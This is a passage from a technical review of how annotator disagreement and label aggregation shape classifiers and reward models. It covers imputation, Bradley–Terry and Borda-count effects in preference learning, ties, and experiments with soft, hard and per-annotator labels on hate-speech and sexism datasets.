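where n is the number of training labels, and I_S and I_T measure how much information a label carries about the model's parameters in the training data and in the texts where people will use the model. In the two-type example, the trace is the sum, over the types, of a type's share in use divided by its share in training. It is 2 for the full file and about 6 after the skips. The limit is therefore three times as high for the same number of labels, and 5.5 times as high once the lost labels count as well. Nearly all of the increase comes from the graphic texts. If annotators had skipped every one of them, the formula would give no guarantee at all.

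Missing answers do more harm when the model is too simple for the data. A model that can learn only one probability for all texts learns 15 per cent instead of 40. Counting each surviving graphic text ten times corrects this, and *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) concludes from earlier work that such weighting is needed when the model is misspecified. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models can represent almost anything and so come close to being well-specified. They are plausibly right about what such models can represent, but a model trained on only a handful of graphic examples may still predict their labels from patterns in the mild ones.

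When skipping depends on the label itself, deletion biases the predictions too. Hughes and colleagues describe a partial exception for logistic regression. If the chance of a skip depends on the label but not on the features, deletion shifts only the baseline and leaves the effect of each feature intact. Suppose annotators respond 50 per cent of the time when their label would be "offensive" and 90 per cent of the time when it would not. Deletion then multiplies the predicted odds of "offensive" by 5/9 for every text. The model still ranks texts in the right order, but its probabilities are too low. A text that 60 per cent of people would call offensive gets a predicted probability of 45 per cent, so a filter with a threshold of 50 per cent would leave it up.

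### Filling gaps once, and many times

Imputation keeps incomplete rows by filling in the missing answers. Single imputation, which fills each blank once, understates uncertainty because the usual standard error formula counts the filled-in answers as observed ones. Suppose the original 100 annotators are a random sample from a larger pool, and the analyst believes that the 26 skips are random. The analyst fills each blank at random, with a 27 per cent probability of "offensive". The formula then uses 100 answers and gives a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, but only 74 people answered, and the standard error with 74 answers is 5.2 points.

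Multiple imputation makes the guessing visible:

1. Draw a plausible value for the share of "offensive" answers, since the 27 per cent is itself an estimate, and use it to fill the 26 blanks at random.
2. Repeat this to make m completed files.
3. Calculate the share and its variance in each file.
4. Average the m shares, and combine the variances by Rubin's rules:

T = Ū + (1 + 1/m)B.

Ū is the average variance within the files, and B is the variance of the estimates between files. *Why and when multiple imputation works* explains that the extra B/m allows for the limited number of files. With 20 files, √Ū is about 4.4 points, √B is about 2.6, and the total standard error returns to 5.2. According to *Robust variance estimation for multiple imputation using predictive mean matching* (2026), the formula can overstate or understate the uncertainty if the imputation and the later analysis rest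 on conflicting assumptions.

Multiple imputation doesn't correct a wrong assumption about the skipped answers. Here it gives 27 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 17 to 37, which excludes the true figure of 40. If the file records who belongs to the targeted group, as in the version with 39 members, filling the blanks from that group's own answers adds about 20 "offensive" answers and gives 40 per cent. Weighting by group also gives 40 per cent. *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting* (Seaman, White and colleagues, 2012) explains that weighting requires a model only of who has complete data, while imputation requires a model of the missing values but usually makes better use of the data.

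Imputation may add nothing for a classifier that has every text but lacks some labels. Hughes and colleagues point out that when only the outcome is missing and there is no outside information about it, the incomplete rows contain no information about how features relate to outcomes, and deleting them is the better choice. The annotator's answers to other texts could provide that outside information. However, training on all m completed copies of the dataset would not pass the uncertainty about missing labels on to the model. The loss averages across the copies, which has almost the same effect as giving each missing answer one soft label.

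### Dropping items without a majority

Removing items without a clear majority deletes data based on the answers, as does discarding answers that differ from the rest. The argument that skips based on features do not harm a classifier therefore does not apply.

Dropping texts with close votes shrinks the minority's share of both soft labels and majority labels. Suppose that five annotators judge each of many similar texts, that 40 per cent of the annotator pool would call each text offensive, and that the project keeps a text only if at least four annotators agree. The project would drop 58 per cent of the texts, and the average soft label would fall from 40 per cent "offensive" across all the texts to 29 per cent across those it kept. If the pool were evenly split, the average would stay at 50 per cent, but the project would drop 62.5 per cent of the texts. The model would therefore have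 the fewest examples of the texts that divide people most evenly.

Someone who has only the cleaned file can't correct for the missing texts by weighting, because every text with a three-to-two vote was removed and none are left to count more heavily. Unusually, the missing answers are known here because the project still has the votes, and it could keep them in the file with almost no extra effort.

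## What the mathematics says about pooled preference comparisons

The mathematics so far covers labels on single items, such as "offensive" on a comment, but reward models usually learn from comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two chatbot replies and picks the better one, and training turns many such choices into a score for each reply. Training normally ignores which annotator made each choice, so when annotators disagree, the training loss determines how their preferences combine.

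### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each reply has a number r, its reward, and the chance that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A ≻ B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Cheng and colleagues' analysis. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. A gap of 0 means an even split, and a gap of 1 means that 73 per cent prefer the higher-scoring reply. Training adjusts the rewards to minimise the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons.

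Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators prefer A to B. If the file keeps every vote, the average loss for a gap Δ is

−0.6 log σ(Δ) − 0.4 log σ(−Δ),

which is lowest when σ(Δ) = 0.6. The gap is then ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

If the project keeps only the majority label, the second term disappears. The loss then keeps falling as the model grows more certain, as with any hard label, so training widens the gap without limit. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) points out that there is no finite optimum once all the labels for a pair agree. In practice, penalizing large rewards or stopping training early limits the growth. The size of the gap then depends on those settings rather than on how close the vote was.

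Keeping every vote doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will reflect the split. A second stage of training makes high-reward replies more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), states that in the ideal case this stage multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and a larger β means a weaker penalty. If A and B start out equally likely and A's reward is 0.41 higher, the chatbot gives A about 60 per cent of the time when β is 1 and about 98 per cent of the time when β is 10.

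### Three replies and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with three or more replies, pooling annotators' comparisons ranks the replies by a voting rule called Borda count. A reply's Borda score is the sum of the shares of annotators who prefer it to each of the other replies.

The theorem follows from what happens at the minimum of the loss, where a tiny change to any one reward makes no difference. For each reply a, this requires

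Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a ≻ b), summed over every other reply b.

The right-hand side is the Borda score, and the left-hand side is the model's prediction of it. Replies with higher rewards always have higher predicted totals, so ranking replies by reward must give the same order as ranking them by Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results.

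Training therefore matches each reply's total but may get individual comparisons between replies wrong. Suppose a user asks for a joke. Reply A is a joke about an accent, B is a pun, and C politely declines. Sixty per cent of annotators rank them A, B, C. The other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, because they would rather have no joke than the one about the accent.

| Reply | Share who prefer it to each other reply | Borda score | Fitted reward |
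|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 (to B) + 0.6 (to C) | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.4 (to A) + 1.0 (to C) | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.4 (to A) + 0 (to B) | 0.4 | 0 |

B gets the highest reward, although only 40 per cent of annotators prefer it to A. The fitted rewards imply that 58 per cent do. No set of rewards could match all three comparisons. A beats B and C by the same margin, so B and C would need equal rewards, but everyone prefers B to C.

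Majority labels make A the winner instead. They replace each vote share with 1 or 0, so a reply's total becomes the number of contests it wins, which is Copeland's rule. A wins two contests, B one and C none. (The rewards again need a penalty to stay finite.) Keeping all the votes helps the 40 per cent in this example, because the totals then reflect how many of them put A last.

### Replies that nobody puts first

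Although C is nobody's first choice, whether it is included determines whether A or B wins. Without it, A beats B by 60 to 40. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for any mix of replies, weighting each opponent by how often it appears. If a project draws both replies in each comparison from the same pool, B wins only when C makes up more than a fifth of the pool. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds the same dependence on sampling in a case where majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

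Near-duplicates can also change the result. Suppose the project adds three paraphrases of the pun, and annotators are evenly split between any two versions. A now scores 3.0 and each version of the pun scores 2.9, so the pun loses its lead because it has more copies. This is a practical problem because language models produce paraphrases easily. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies with many close neighbours, but someone must first decide how to measure closeness.

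### When the compromise is welcome

Borda count favours replies that many people find acceptable over replies that fewer people love. That seems right in the joke example, because the pun is nobody's last choice. A chatbot that talks to everyone has good reason to avoid a joke that 40 per cent of people like less than a refusal.

Suppose the user asks whether a herbal remedy cures cancer. A says plainly that it does not, B says that opinions differ, and C changes the subject. If the votes are the same as before, B wins again, but this time the compromise is worse than the majority's choice. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of votes with five people and three colours, and calls the result counterintuitive. Whether the result is a fault depends on what the replies contain, which a rule that uses only the votes can't consider.

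The votes also don't record how strongly people prefer one reply to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom are well off. Most users would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US award for students from low-income families, but the poorer students badly need to know about it. Suppose that 80 per cent of users lose 1 point of benefit from a reply that mentions the grant, and 20 per cent gain 20 points. The average benefit is 3.2 points, but the reply gets a reward 1.39 lower than one that leaves the grant out.

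No training method can fix this using comparisons alone. If half the users gain 3 points from a reply and the other half lose 1, the votes split evenly and the average benefit is +1. The votes also split evenly if half gain 1 and half lose 3, but the average is then −1. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled training ranks replies by average benefit when people's scores vary around the average in the same way for every reply, and independently from one reply to the next. This condition fits contested replies poorly, because people's scores vary more on them than on other replies.

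Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the joke example, the majority could make A win if just over a third of them, or a fifth of all annotators, pretended to prefer C to B, because B's score would then fall below A's. Paid annotators may have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might.

### Learning a distribution of rewards

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of rewards for each reply. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the chance that an annotator prefers A to B becomes

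Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. This can fit the joke example closely. If A, B and C have means of 3, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 10, 0.3 and 0.3, the model predicts that 58 per cent prefer A to B, 62 per cent prefer A to C and 99 per cent prefer B to C. A has the highest mean, but its tenth percentile is about −10, compared with 0.6 for B. Whoever uses the model then has to choose openly between the reply with the best average and the one with the least bad downside.

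They tested the method in 2023 on reward models built from Llama 2, now an old language model. Half of the training comparisons were based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, with no label showing which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, an ordinary reward model gave the harmful reply the higher reward 25 per cent of the time. A version that assigned probabilities to ten reward levels for each reply favoured the harmful one 32 per cent of the time when replies were compared by their average reward, but only 13 per cent when they were compared by the first percentile. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66 per cent, against 68 for the ordinary model.

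The improvement therefore came from reading the distribution cautiously. The disagreement in this test came from two sets of instructions, so the test provides little evidence about people with different values. A wide spread also doesn't show who disagrees or why, and a cautious rule lowers the score of a divisive reply whether the objection concerns safety or taste.

Halpern and colleagues describe newer methods that keep more of the structure. Some fit a separate reward model to each group of annotators. Another, from 2025, fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed vote shares. For the joke, one model with a weight of 0.6 could rank the replies A, B, C, and a second with a weight of 0.4 could rank them B, C, A. Together they would exactly reproduce the vote shares in every contest.

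### Ties and forced choices

Annotators often see no difference between two replies, but many projects make them choose anyway. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, studied the effect using a 1967 extension of the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A ≻ B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + θe^r(B)).

Swapping A and B gives the chance that an annotator prefers B, and ties take up the remaining probability. The number θ sets how readily annotators call a tie, and θ = 1 gives the ordinary model. If θ is 2 and the true gap is 0.41, then 42.9 per cent of annotators choose A, 25.0 per cent choose B and 32.1 per cent call a tie.

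| Treatment of ties | Share for A | Share for B | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record ties and use the extended model | 42.9% | 25.0% | 0.41 |
| Force a choice | 58.9% | 41.1% | 0.36 |
| Drop the ties | 63.2% | 36.8% | 0.54 |

Liu and colleagues assume that annotators who see no difference choose at random when forced, so each reply gets half of the ties and the gap shrinks. They prove that it shrinks by at most ln((1 + θ²)/2θ), which is 0.22 here. Dropping the ties has the opposite effect. From the same model, the estimated gap becomes

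Δ + ln((1 + θe^Δ) / (θ + e^Δ)),

which overstates any positive gap by up to ln θ, or 0.69 here. Like dropping items without a majority, this is deletion that depends on the answer.

The distortion is worse when some pairs attract many more ties than others. Suppose that on one pair, 83 of 100 annotators prefer the first reply and 17 prefer the second. On another, 10 prefer the first, 2 prefer the second and 88 see no difference. Dropping the ties gives both pairs a gap of about 1.6, so the second pair appears to show a strong preference even though most annotators had none. If annotators were forced to choose and the 88 split evenly, the second pair's gap would be about 0.16.

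But forced choices hide whether annotators are indifferent or divided. The votes split roughly 50–50 if everyone is indifferent between two replies, and also if two equal camps each strongly dislike the other's favourite. A tie option would separate the two cases, since indifferent annotators would always choose it and divided ones never would. The common convention of counting each tie as half a vote for each reply merges them again. The extended model also has trouble separating them if it uses one θ for the whole dataset, because it then predicts the same share of ties, (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), for every pair with equal rewards.

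The assumption that indifferent annotators choose at random may also understate the harm of forced choice. If they tend to pick the longer reply, the reward model learns to favour length. Liu and colleagues offer a correction for existing data without ties, but it needs a value for θ, and many combinations of θ and Δ fit the same forced-choice percentage. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) extends the modelling of ties to a method that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model.

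### When a reward model overrules everybody

The Borda theorem assumes that each reply's reward can be adjusted independently. Real reward models calculate rewards from features of the text, so changing one reply's reward changes others too. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) showed that a reward model that adds up weighted features can rank a reply below one that everybody likes less, which Borda count never does.

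Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why using an example with only one annotator. In everyday terms, the annotator cares a lot about accuracy and a little about detail. One reply is far more detailed than the other two, which are almost identical, except that one is very slightly more accurate and less detailed. If the total weight the model can give the two features is limited, it lowers the loss most by putting nearly all of it on detail, because detail decides two of the three comparisons. It then ranks the two similar replies in the wrong order. Disagreements among several annotators can limit the weights in much the same way.

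Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible formulas, including small neural networks of any fixed width, can still overrule a unanimous preference. For weighted sums of features, they show that this failure disappears under suitable assumptions if the differences between paired replies are all the same size and spread evenly across all directions. No real dataset has comparisons like that, though a project could get closer by choosing its comparisons more carefully. The proofs establish that failures are possible, but not how often they would occur in a large reward model.

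### Choosing the voting rule deliberately

In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of learned voting rules, An and Du (2026) conclude that a training loss is a voting rule, whether or not anyone meant to adopt one. The alternatives are now more practical than in 2023. An, Nakshbandi and Du designed losses meant to imitate Copeland's rule and Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual votes. They proved that the Copeland loss follows the majority on a single pair. With several replies, however, the loss weights each contest by its margin, which Copeland's rule ignores, so in the limit it comes closer to Kemeny's rule. For the joke, both rules put A first.

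Nash learning from human feedback looks for a chatbot whose replies would win at least half the votes, on average, against those of any rival. It doesn't need to give each reply a single score. In the joke example, that chatbot always gives A. When majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, it picks among the replies at random.

Neither approach specifically protects the 40 per cent, since both follow the majority wherever it is consistent. They also matter less if preferences are well behaved. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) show in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that pooled training respects majorities under assumptions that they consider mild. When the vote shares fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, pooled training always agrees with the majority, because a reply has the higher reward whenever more than half of annotators prefer it. The joke example breaks this condition, as do other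 cases in which one group ranks a popular reply last.

Another way to judge the rules is by distortion, the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit a method delivers. Halpern and colleagues find that when annotators reliably pick the reply they value more, the worst-case distortion of pooled training is at least about twice that of Nash learning. However, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that pooled training comes close to the best possible average when the compared replies have the same distribution as the original chatbot's output, and that the loss is moderate unless the two distributions differ greatly. A method can still produce a bad outcome for a small group even if its average benefit is high.

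*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) warns against applying theorems about elections directly to chatbots. Voters in an election rank a fixed list of candidates, whereas annotators see only a few of an unlimited number of possible replies, and the reward model must predict how people would judge the rest.

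## Training experiments that change how labels are combined

In theory, training on majority labels makes a classifier's probabilities too extreme but often leaves its top answer the same. Researchers can test this by keeping the texts, annotators and network fixed and changing only the training target.

### Three training targets

Most of these experiments start from an encoder, a pretrained language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. A final layer, called a head, turns those numbers into probabilities. The experiments differ in the loss they calculate for each text.

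| Design | Loss for one text | What the target keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | −log p(majority answer) | The winning answer |
| Soft label | −Σ q_k log p_k | The share of votes for each answer |
| Per-annotator model | −Σ log p_j(y_j), summed over the annotators who answered | Who gave which answer |

In the last row, each annotator j has a separate head, p_j is the probability from that head, and y_j is the annotator's answer. Annotators who never saw the text add nothing to the loss, so missing answers don't need to be filled in. If all the heads were identical, this loss would equal the soft-label loss multiplied by the number of answers. Any advantage over soft labels must therefore come from differences between the heads.

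Most current per-annotator models follow Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021; journal version 2022). *Dealing with Disagreements* used the Gab Hate Corpus, which contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labeled by at least three of 18 annotators. Every design had to predict the majority label, and the per-annotator designs did so by taking a majority vote of their 18 predictions.

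The usual score for this is F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged posts that are hateful according to the majority) with recall R (the share of hateful posts that the model flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

| Design | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 49.5% | 68.8% | 57.3% |
| A separate network for each annotator | 64.0% | 46.1% | 53.5% |
| Shared encoder, one head per annotator | 59.0% | 60.0% | 59.5% |

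Because the heads share an encoder, each one benefits from texts that its annotator never saw. The shared-encoder model beat the hard-label model by about two points, raising fewer false alarms but missing more hate speech. A moderator who would rather check too many posts than too few might still prefer the hard-label model.

The per-annotator model beat the hard-label model on only two of six emotions from GoEmotions, which had 82 annotators. Some annotators had labelled very little, and a few of the per-annotator model's heads had no positive examples. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the per-annotator model led on four emotions, but the two models' scores still largely overlapped. The clearer benefit was that the spread of the heads' predictions tracked actual disagreement among annotators better than the hard-label model's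 probabilities did.

### Many votes per picture

The prediction about probabilities is easiest to test when each item has many votes. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with human votes on which of ten categories each one belongs to. They trained a network from scratch on four fifths of the photographs and tested it on the rest, repeating the comparison ten times.

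The network's accuracy was 85.7 per cent with majority labels and 86.9 per cent with soft labels. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 7.0 percentage points with majority labels and 1.9 with soft labels. Soft labels hardly changed the network's top answers but made its probabilities much more reliable, as we would expect from the theorem of Cheng and colleagues.

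Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also tried drawing one vote at random for each photograph before every pass through the data and training on it as a hard label. The average of −log p over those draws is −Σ q_k log p_k, so the expected loss is the same as with soft labels. Cross-entropy against the human vote shares was also similar, at 0.505 with random draws and 0.510 with soft labels, compared with 0.728 for majority vote.

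However, the draws had to be fresh. Keeping the same draw for 50 passes raised the loss to 0.669. In theory, training on one random annotator's answer per item does no harm given enough data, but this network was trained on the same 8,000 photographs 200 times and could presumably memorise whichever answers were drawn. Most annotation projects have only one set of labels and train on it repeatedly, so the theory may not hold for them.

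With only five votes per photograph, fresh random draws did slightly better than soft labels (0.560 against 0.586). A soft label based on five people is a rough estimate, and random draws may stop the network from fitting that estimate too closely.

### Sexism in three Arabic dialects

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) ran the comparison on sexism, a subject more likely to divide people by their values than photographs of cats and lorries. Its dataset, MuDAS, contains 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not. Annotators disagreed on 34.1 per cent of the comments.

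Carelessness probably explains only a small part of this disagreement. The annotators gave the expected answer on at least 95 per cent of hidden check items, although these were clear cases. On 96 comments they saw again in a later batch, they repeated their earlier answer 93.4 per cent of the time. If every changed answer were a random slip, slips would split the panel on about one comment in ten, but the panel split on one in three.

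Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic encoders with each of the three targets. They tested them within each dialect and on all the dialects together, using several measures:

- **Macro-F1** is F1 calculated separately for "sexist" and "not sexist", then averaged. It compares the model's decision with the majority label.
- **Manhattan distance** is 2|s − ŝ|, where s is the share of annotators who called the comment sexist and ŝ is the model's predicted share. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for the opposite of a unanimous verdict.
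- **Disagreement F1** is F1 for finding contested comments. The model marks a comment as contested if its predicted share rounds to one or two votes out of three.
- **Disagreement AUROC** is the chance that a randomly chosen contested comment gets a prediction closer to 50 per cent than a randomly chosen unanimous one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The averages for both encoders on the three single-dialect tests were:

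| Design | Macro-F1 | Manhattan distance | Average error in the predicted vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 0.751 | 0.508 | 25.4 points |
| Soft label | 0.751 | 0.486 | 24.3 points |
| Per-annotator model | 0.755 | 0.470 | 23.5 points |

Again the decisions stayed much the same while the predicted shares improved, but only by one or two percentage points. Bazaid and Zubiaga compared each of the two other designs with hard labels, using two encoders and four test sets, which made 16 comparisons. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in macro-F1 included zero in all 16. The interval for the difference in Manhattan distance excluded zero in five, and in one of those five the distance had increased, which is a worse result.

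Soft labels moved predictions closer to the annotators' labels on contested comments in seven of eight cases, but further from them on unanimous comments in six, a difference the averages don't show. This happens when a model's predictions become less extreme on all comments. If a prediction falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the distance drops from 0.47 to 0.27 on a comment with two "sexist" votes out of three, but rises from 0.2 to 0.4 on a comment with three.

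The per-annotator model's lower distance may come partly from how it expresses its predictions, rather than from better predicting who disagrees. Its predicted share is the fraction of its three heads that output "sexist", so its distance on a unanimous comment can be exactly 0. A hard-label model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a distance of 0.2 on the same comment, although both models classify it correctly. Consistent with this explanation, the per-annotator model's distance from the annotators increased on contested Saudi and Egyptian comments in the single-dialect tests.

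None of the models reliably found the contested comments. A rule that marks every comment as contested gets a disagreement F1 of 0.40 to 0.51, depending on the test set. Only three of the 16 encoder results beat it, and those models marked too many comments as contested, in one case 56 per cent when 25 per cent were. Disagreement AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.67 for the encoders, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for a classifier based on word counts. Soft labels gave a higher AUROC than hard labels in seven of eight cases, but by no more than 0.04.

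This result is more disappointing than it would be if the annotators had changed from comment to comment, because the same three people labelled every comment in a dialect and their differences should have been stable enough to learn. However, each encoder had only about 1,500 training comments per dialect.

Bazaid and Zubiaga found that GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, came somewhat closer to the annotators' vote shares when asked how many of three annotators would call a comment sexist than when asked only whether the comment was sexist. Its distance from the vote shares was 0.36 to 0.49 with the first question and 0.41 to 0.57 with the second. But even with the first question, its disagreement AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.62. Smaller Arabic models had trouble with the answer format, and one gave a number above three for 958 of 1,347 comments.

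Bazaid and Zubiaga also used macro-F1 to choose the best version of each hard-label model during training, but Manhattan distance for the soft-label models. Some of the small differences between designs may come from this difference in measures.

### Disputed posts and averaged heads

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* compared the same three designs on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social-media posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on about half the posts.

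| | Hard label | Soft label | Per-annotator model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts with the majority label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong on hateful-or-offensive disputes | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

Accuracy fell by about 22 points on disputed posts under both hard and soft labels, and by 28 points for the per-annotator model. Accuracy here means matching the majority of three people, and a narrow majority can easily change when more people vote, as the relabelling by Nie and colleagues showed. If 60 per cent of all potential annotators would call a post hateful and 40 per cent would call it offensive, even a model that predicted this split exactly could match only 60 per cent of two-to-one majority labels on such posts. The limit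 is higher where opinion is less evenly divided, so it is unclear how much of the 22-point drop better training could remove.

The confidence figures fit the theory better. The hard-label model was the most confident in its mistakes on these disputes, so a moderator who reviews only uncertain predictions would miss many of those mistakes.

The per-annotator model's poor accuracy is due in large part to the researchers averaging the probabilities from its 106 heads. A smaller version might have heads for the five annotators in the invented grid and correctly learn that Dan and Eve object to jokes about an accent. For a new joke of this kind, their heads might give a 90 per cent probability of "offensive" and the other three 10 per cent. The average would be 42 per cent, so the final answer would be "acceptable", even though the model had learned the minority view. A majority vote of the heads,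 as in the original design, would give the same result.

Averaging 106 heads also changes whose majority the model predicts. The test label comes from the three people who saw the post, but the prediction reflects all 106. If those three were stricter or more lenient than the other annotators, the model loses accuracy even when every head predicts its own annotator correctly. In MuDAS, by contrast, Bazaid and Zubiaga used only the heads of the three people who had labelled the comment, which may help explain why accuracy did not suffer there.

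A moderator could instead read the heads separately or choose which ones count, such as those for annotators from the group a post attacks. An earlier method, jury learning, works this way, but HateXplain lacks the demographic records that jury learning needs.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* concludes that the problem has to be fixed before training, in how projects collect labels, and suggests a graded scale of harm. That may be a good idea, but the experiment doesn't show that it is necessary. The paper evaluates all three designs mainly by how well they match the majority label, which it calls unreliable, and doesn't report how close their predictions came to the vote shares.

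### How a majority score hides harm and benefit

Scoring models against the majority label hides whether they have learned how annotators disagree. For example, when one of three annotators finds a comment offensive, one model might give it a 2 per cent probability of being offensive and another might give it 33 per cent. Both models answer "acceptable" and are scored as correct, although only the second reflects the annotators' disagreement. A third model that answers "offensive" is scored as wrong, even though one of the three annotators would agree with it.

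MuDAS contains real cases of the last kind. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 245 of the models' errors by hand. In 19 of them, most annotators had labelled a derogatory generalisation about women "not sexist", and in 14 of those 19, one annotator had disagreed.

Models with similar scores can also make opposite errors. On the combined test, GPT-5.6 Terra had a macro-F1 of 0.80 and one of the hard-label encoders had 0.77. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too much text as sexist, including religious advice about modest dress, much of which all three annotators had accepted. The encoders missed more sexism without open insults, such as the claim that a wife's duty is obedience.

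The choice of measure can also change a ranking. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite EXIST 2023, a contest on detecting sexism in tweets. The team that ranked first when the organisers scored entries against the majority labels ranked 14th to 16th when they scored entries against the vote shares.

Some apparent benefits come from a weak baseline instead. *Perspectives in Play* (Muscato, Passaro and colleagues, 2025) compared soft labels with majority labels on hate speech, abuse, irony and political stance, using two encoders. Training on soft labels gave a higher macro-F1 in seven of eight comparisons. It also brought predictions closer to the vote shares on every task by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions.

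The largest gain was on the Gab Hate Corpus, where macro-F1 rose from about 48 per cent with majority labels to 72 per cent with soft labels, while accuracy stayed near 92 per cent. About 91 per cent of these posts are not hateful, so a model that always answers "not hateful" gets an F1 of about 96 per cent for that class and 0 for the other, for a macro-F1 of 48 per cent. The majority-label models had evidently learned to give that answer almost every time. Majority labels don't always have this effect. The majority-label model that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained on the same corpus found over two thirds of the hateful posts, and its precision and recall imply a macro-F1 of about 76 per cent, higher than the soft-label result.

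### Grouping annotators by agreement

When a dataset has dozens of annotators, many of them label too little to train a head. Ivey and colleagues suggested grouping annotators by how they answer. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, tested a version of this idea on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, using 40 datasets in 18 languages:

1. Calculate how well each pair of annotators agrees on the items they both labelled, usually with Cohen's kappa.
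2. Treat low agreement as distance and sort the annotators into groups, usually three, with a standard clustering method.
3. Take a majority vote within each group, so that each item has one label per group.
4. Train a model with an output for each group.
5. Take a majority vote of those outputs to get the final answer.

If the same annotators label every item, each annotator forms a group of one. On the hate-speech datasets, the average macro-F1 was 61.2 per cent with majority labels and 73.9 per cent with one head per group. For emotions, the averages were 45.1 and 49.2 per cent.

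Much of this gain again depends on baselines that failed to train. For sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin, where 55 per cent of texts are negative, the majority-label baseline scored 23.5 per cent, close to the 23.7 that always answering "negative" would score. The best grouped model scored 71.8. In Mozambican Portuguese, the baseline scored 26.5, the same as always answering "neutral" would. Grouped models sometimes failed in the same way. For sentiment in Igbo, one scored 23.2, against 72.2 for the majority-label baseline. Where the baseline had trained properly, some gains were modest, such as from 71.6 to 73.0 for Amharic hate speech, and others were larger, such as from 64.6 to 73.6 for Oromo.

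Even the sound comparisons show only that groups can sometimes help a model predict the majority label. They don't test whether a dissenting group's opinion is preserved, because the final step is a majority vote, which Belay and colleagues scored against majority labels.

### Labels from the minority or from an expert

Hard labels can be made by rules other than majority vote. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) used hard labels that marked an emotion as present if any annotator had chosen it. Training on these labels gave the highest F1 (0.616), while training on soft labels gave predictions that matched the vote shares more closely, so models did best on the measure that resembled their training labels.

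Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, trained models on the answer that the fewest annotators had given. They used two English datasets on sexism and two older encoders, BERT and RoBERTa. In one dataset, *Call me sexist, but...*, five annotators judged each post.

| Labels used | Posts labelled sexist | BERT's predictions | RoBERTa's predictions |
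|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 31.5% | 31.5% | 28.3% |
| Minority answer | 34.3% | 43.4% | 48.6% |

Switching to the minority answer raised the share of items labeled sexist by less than three percentage points, but it raised the share predicted to be sexist by about 12 points with BERT and 20 with RoBERTa. (The paper gives the BERT increase as 9.91 points, but the percentages it lists differ by 11.91.) Pandya and colleagues interpret this as the models amplifying a bias in the labels.

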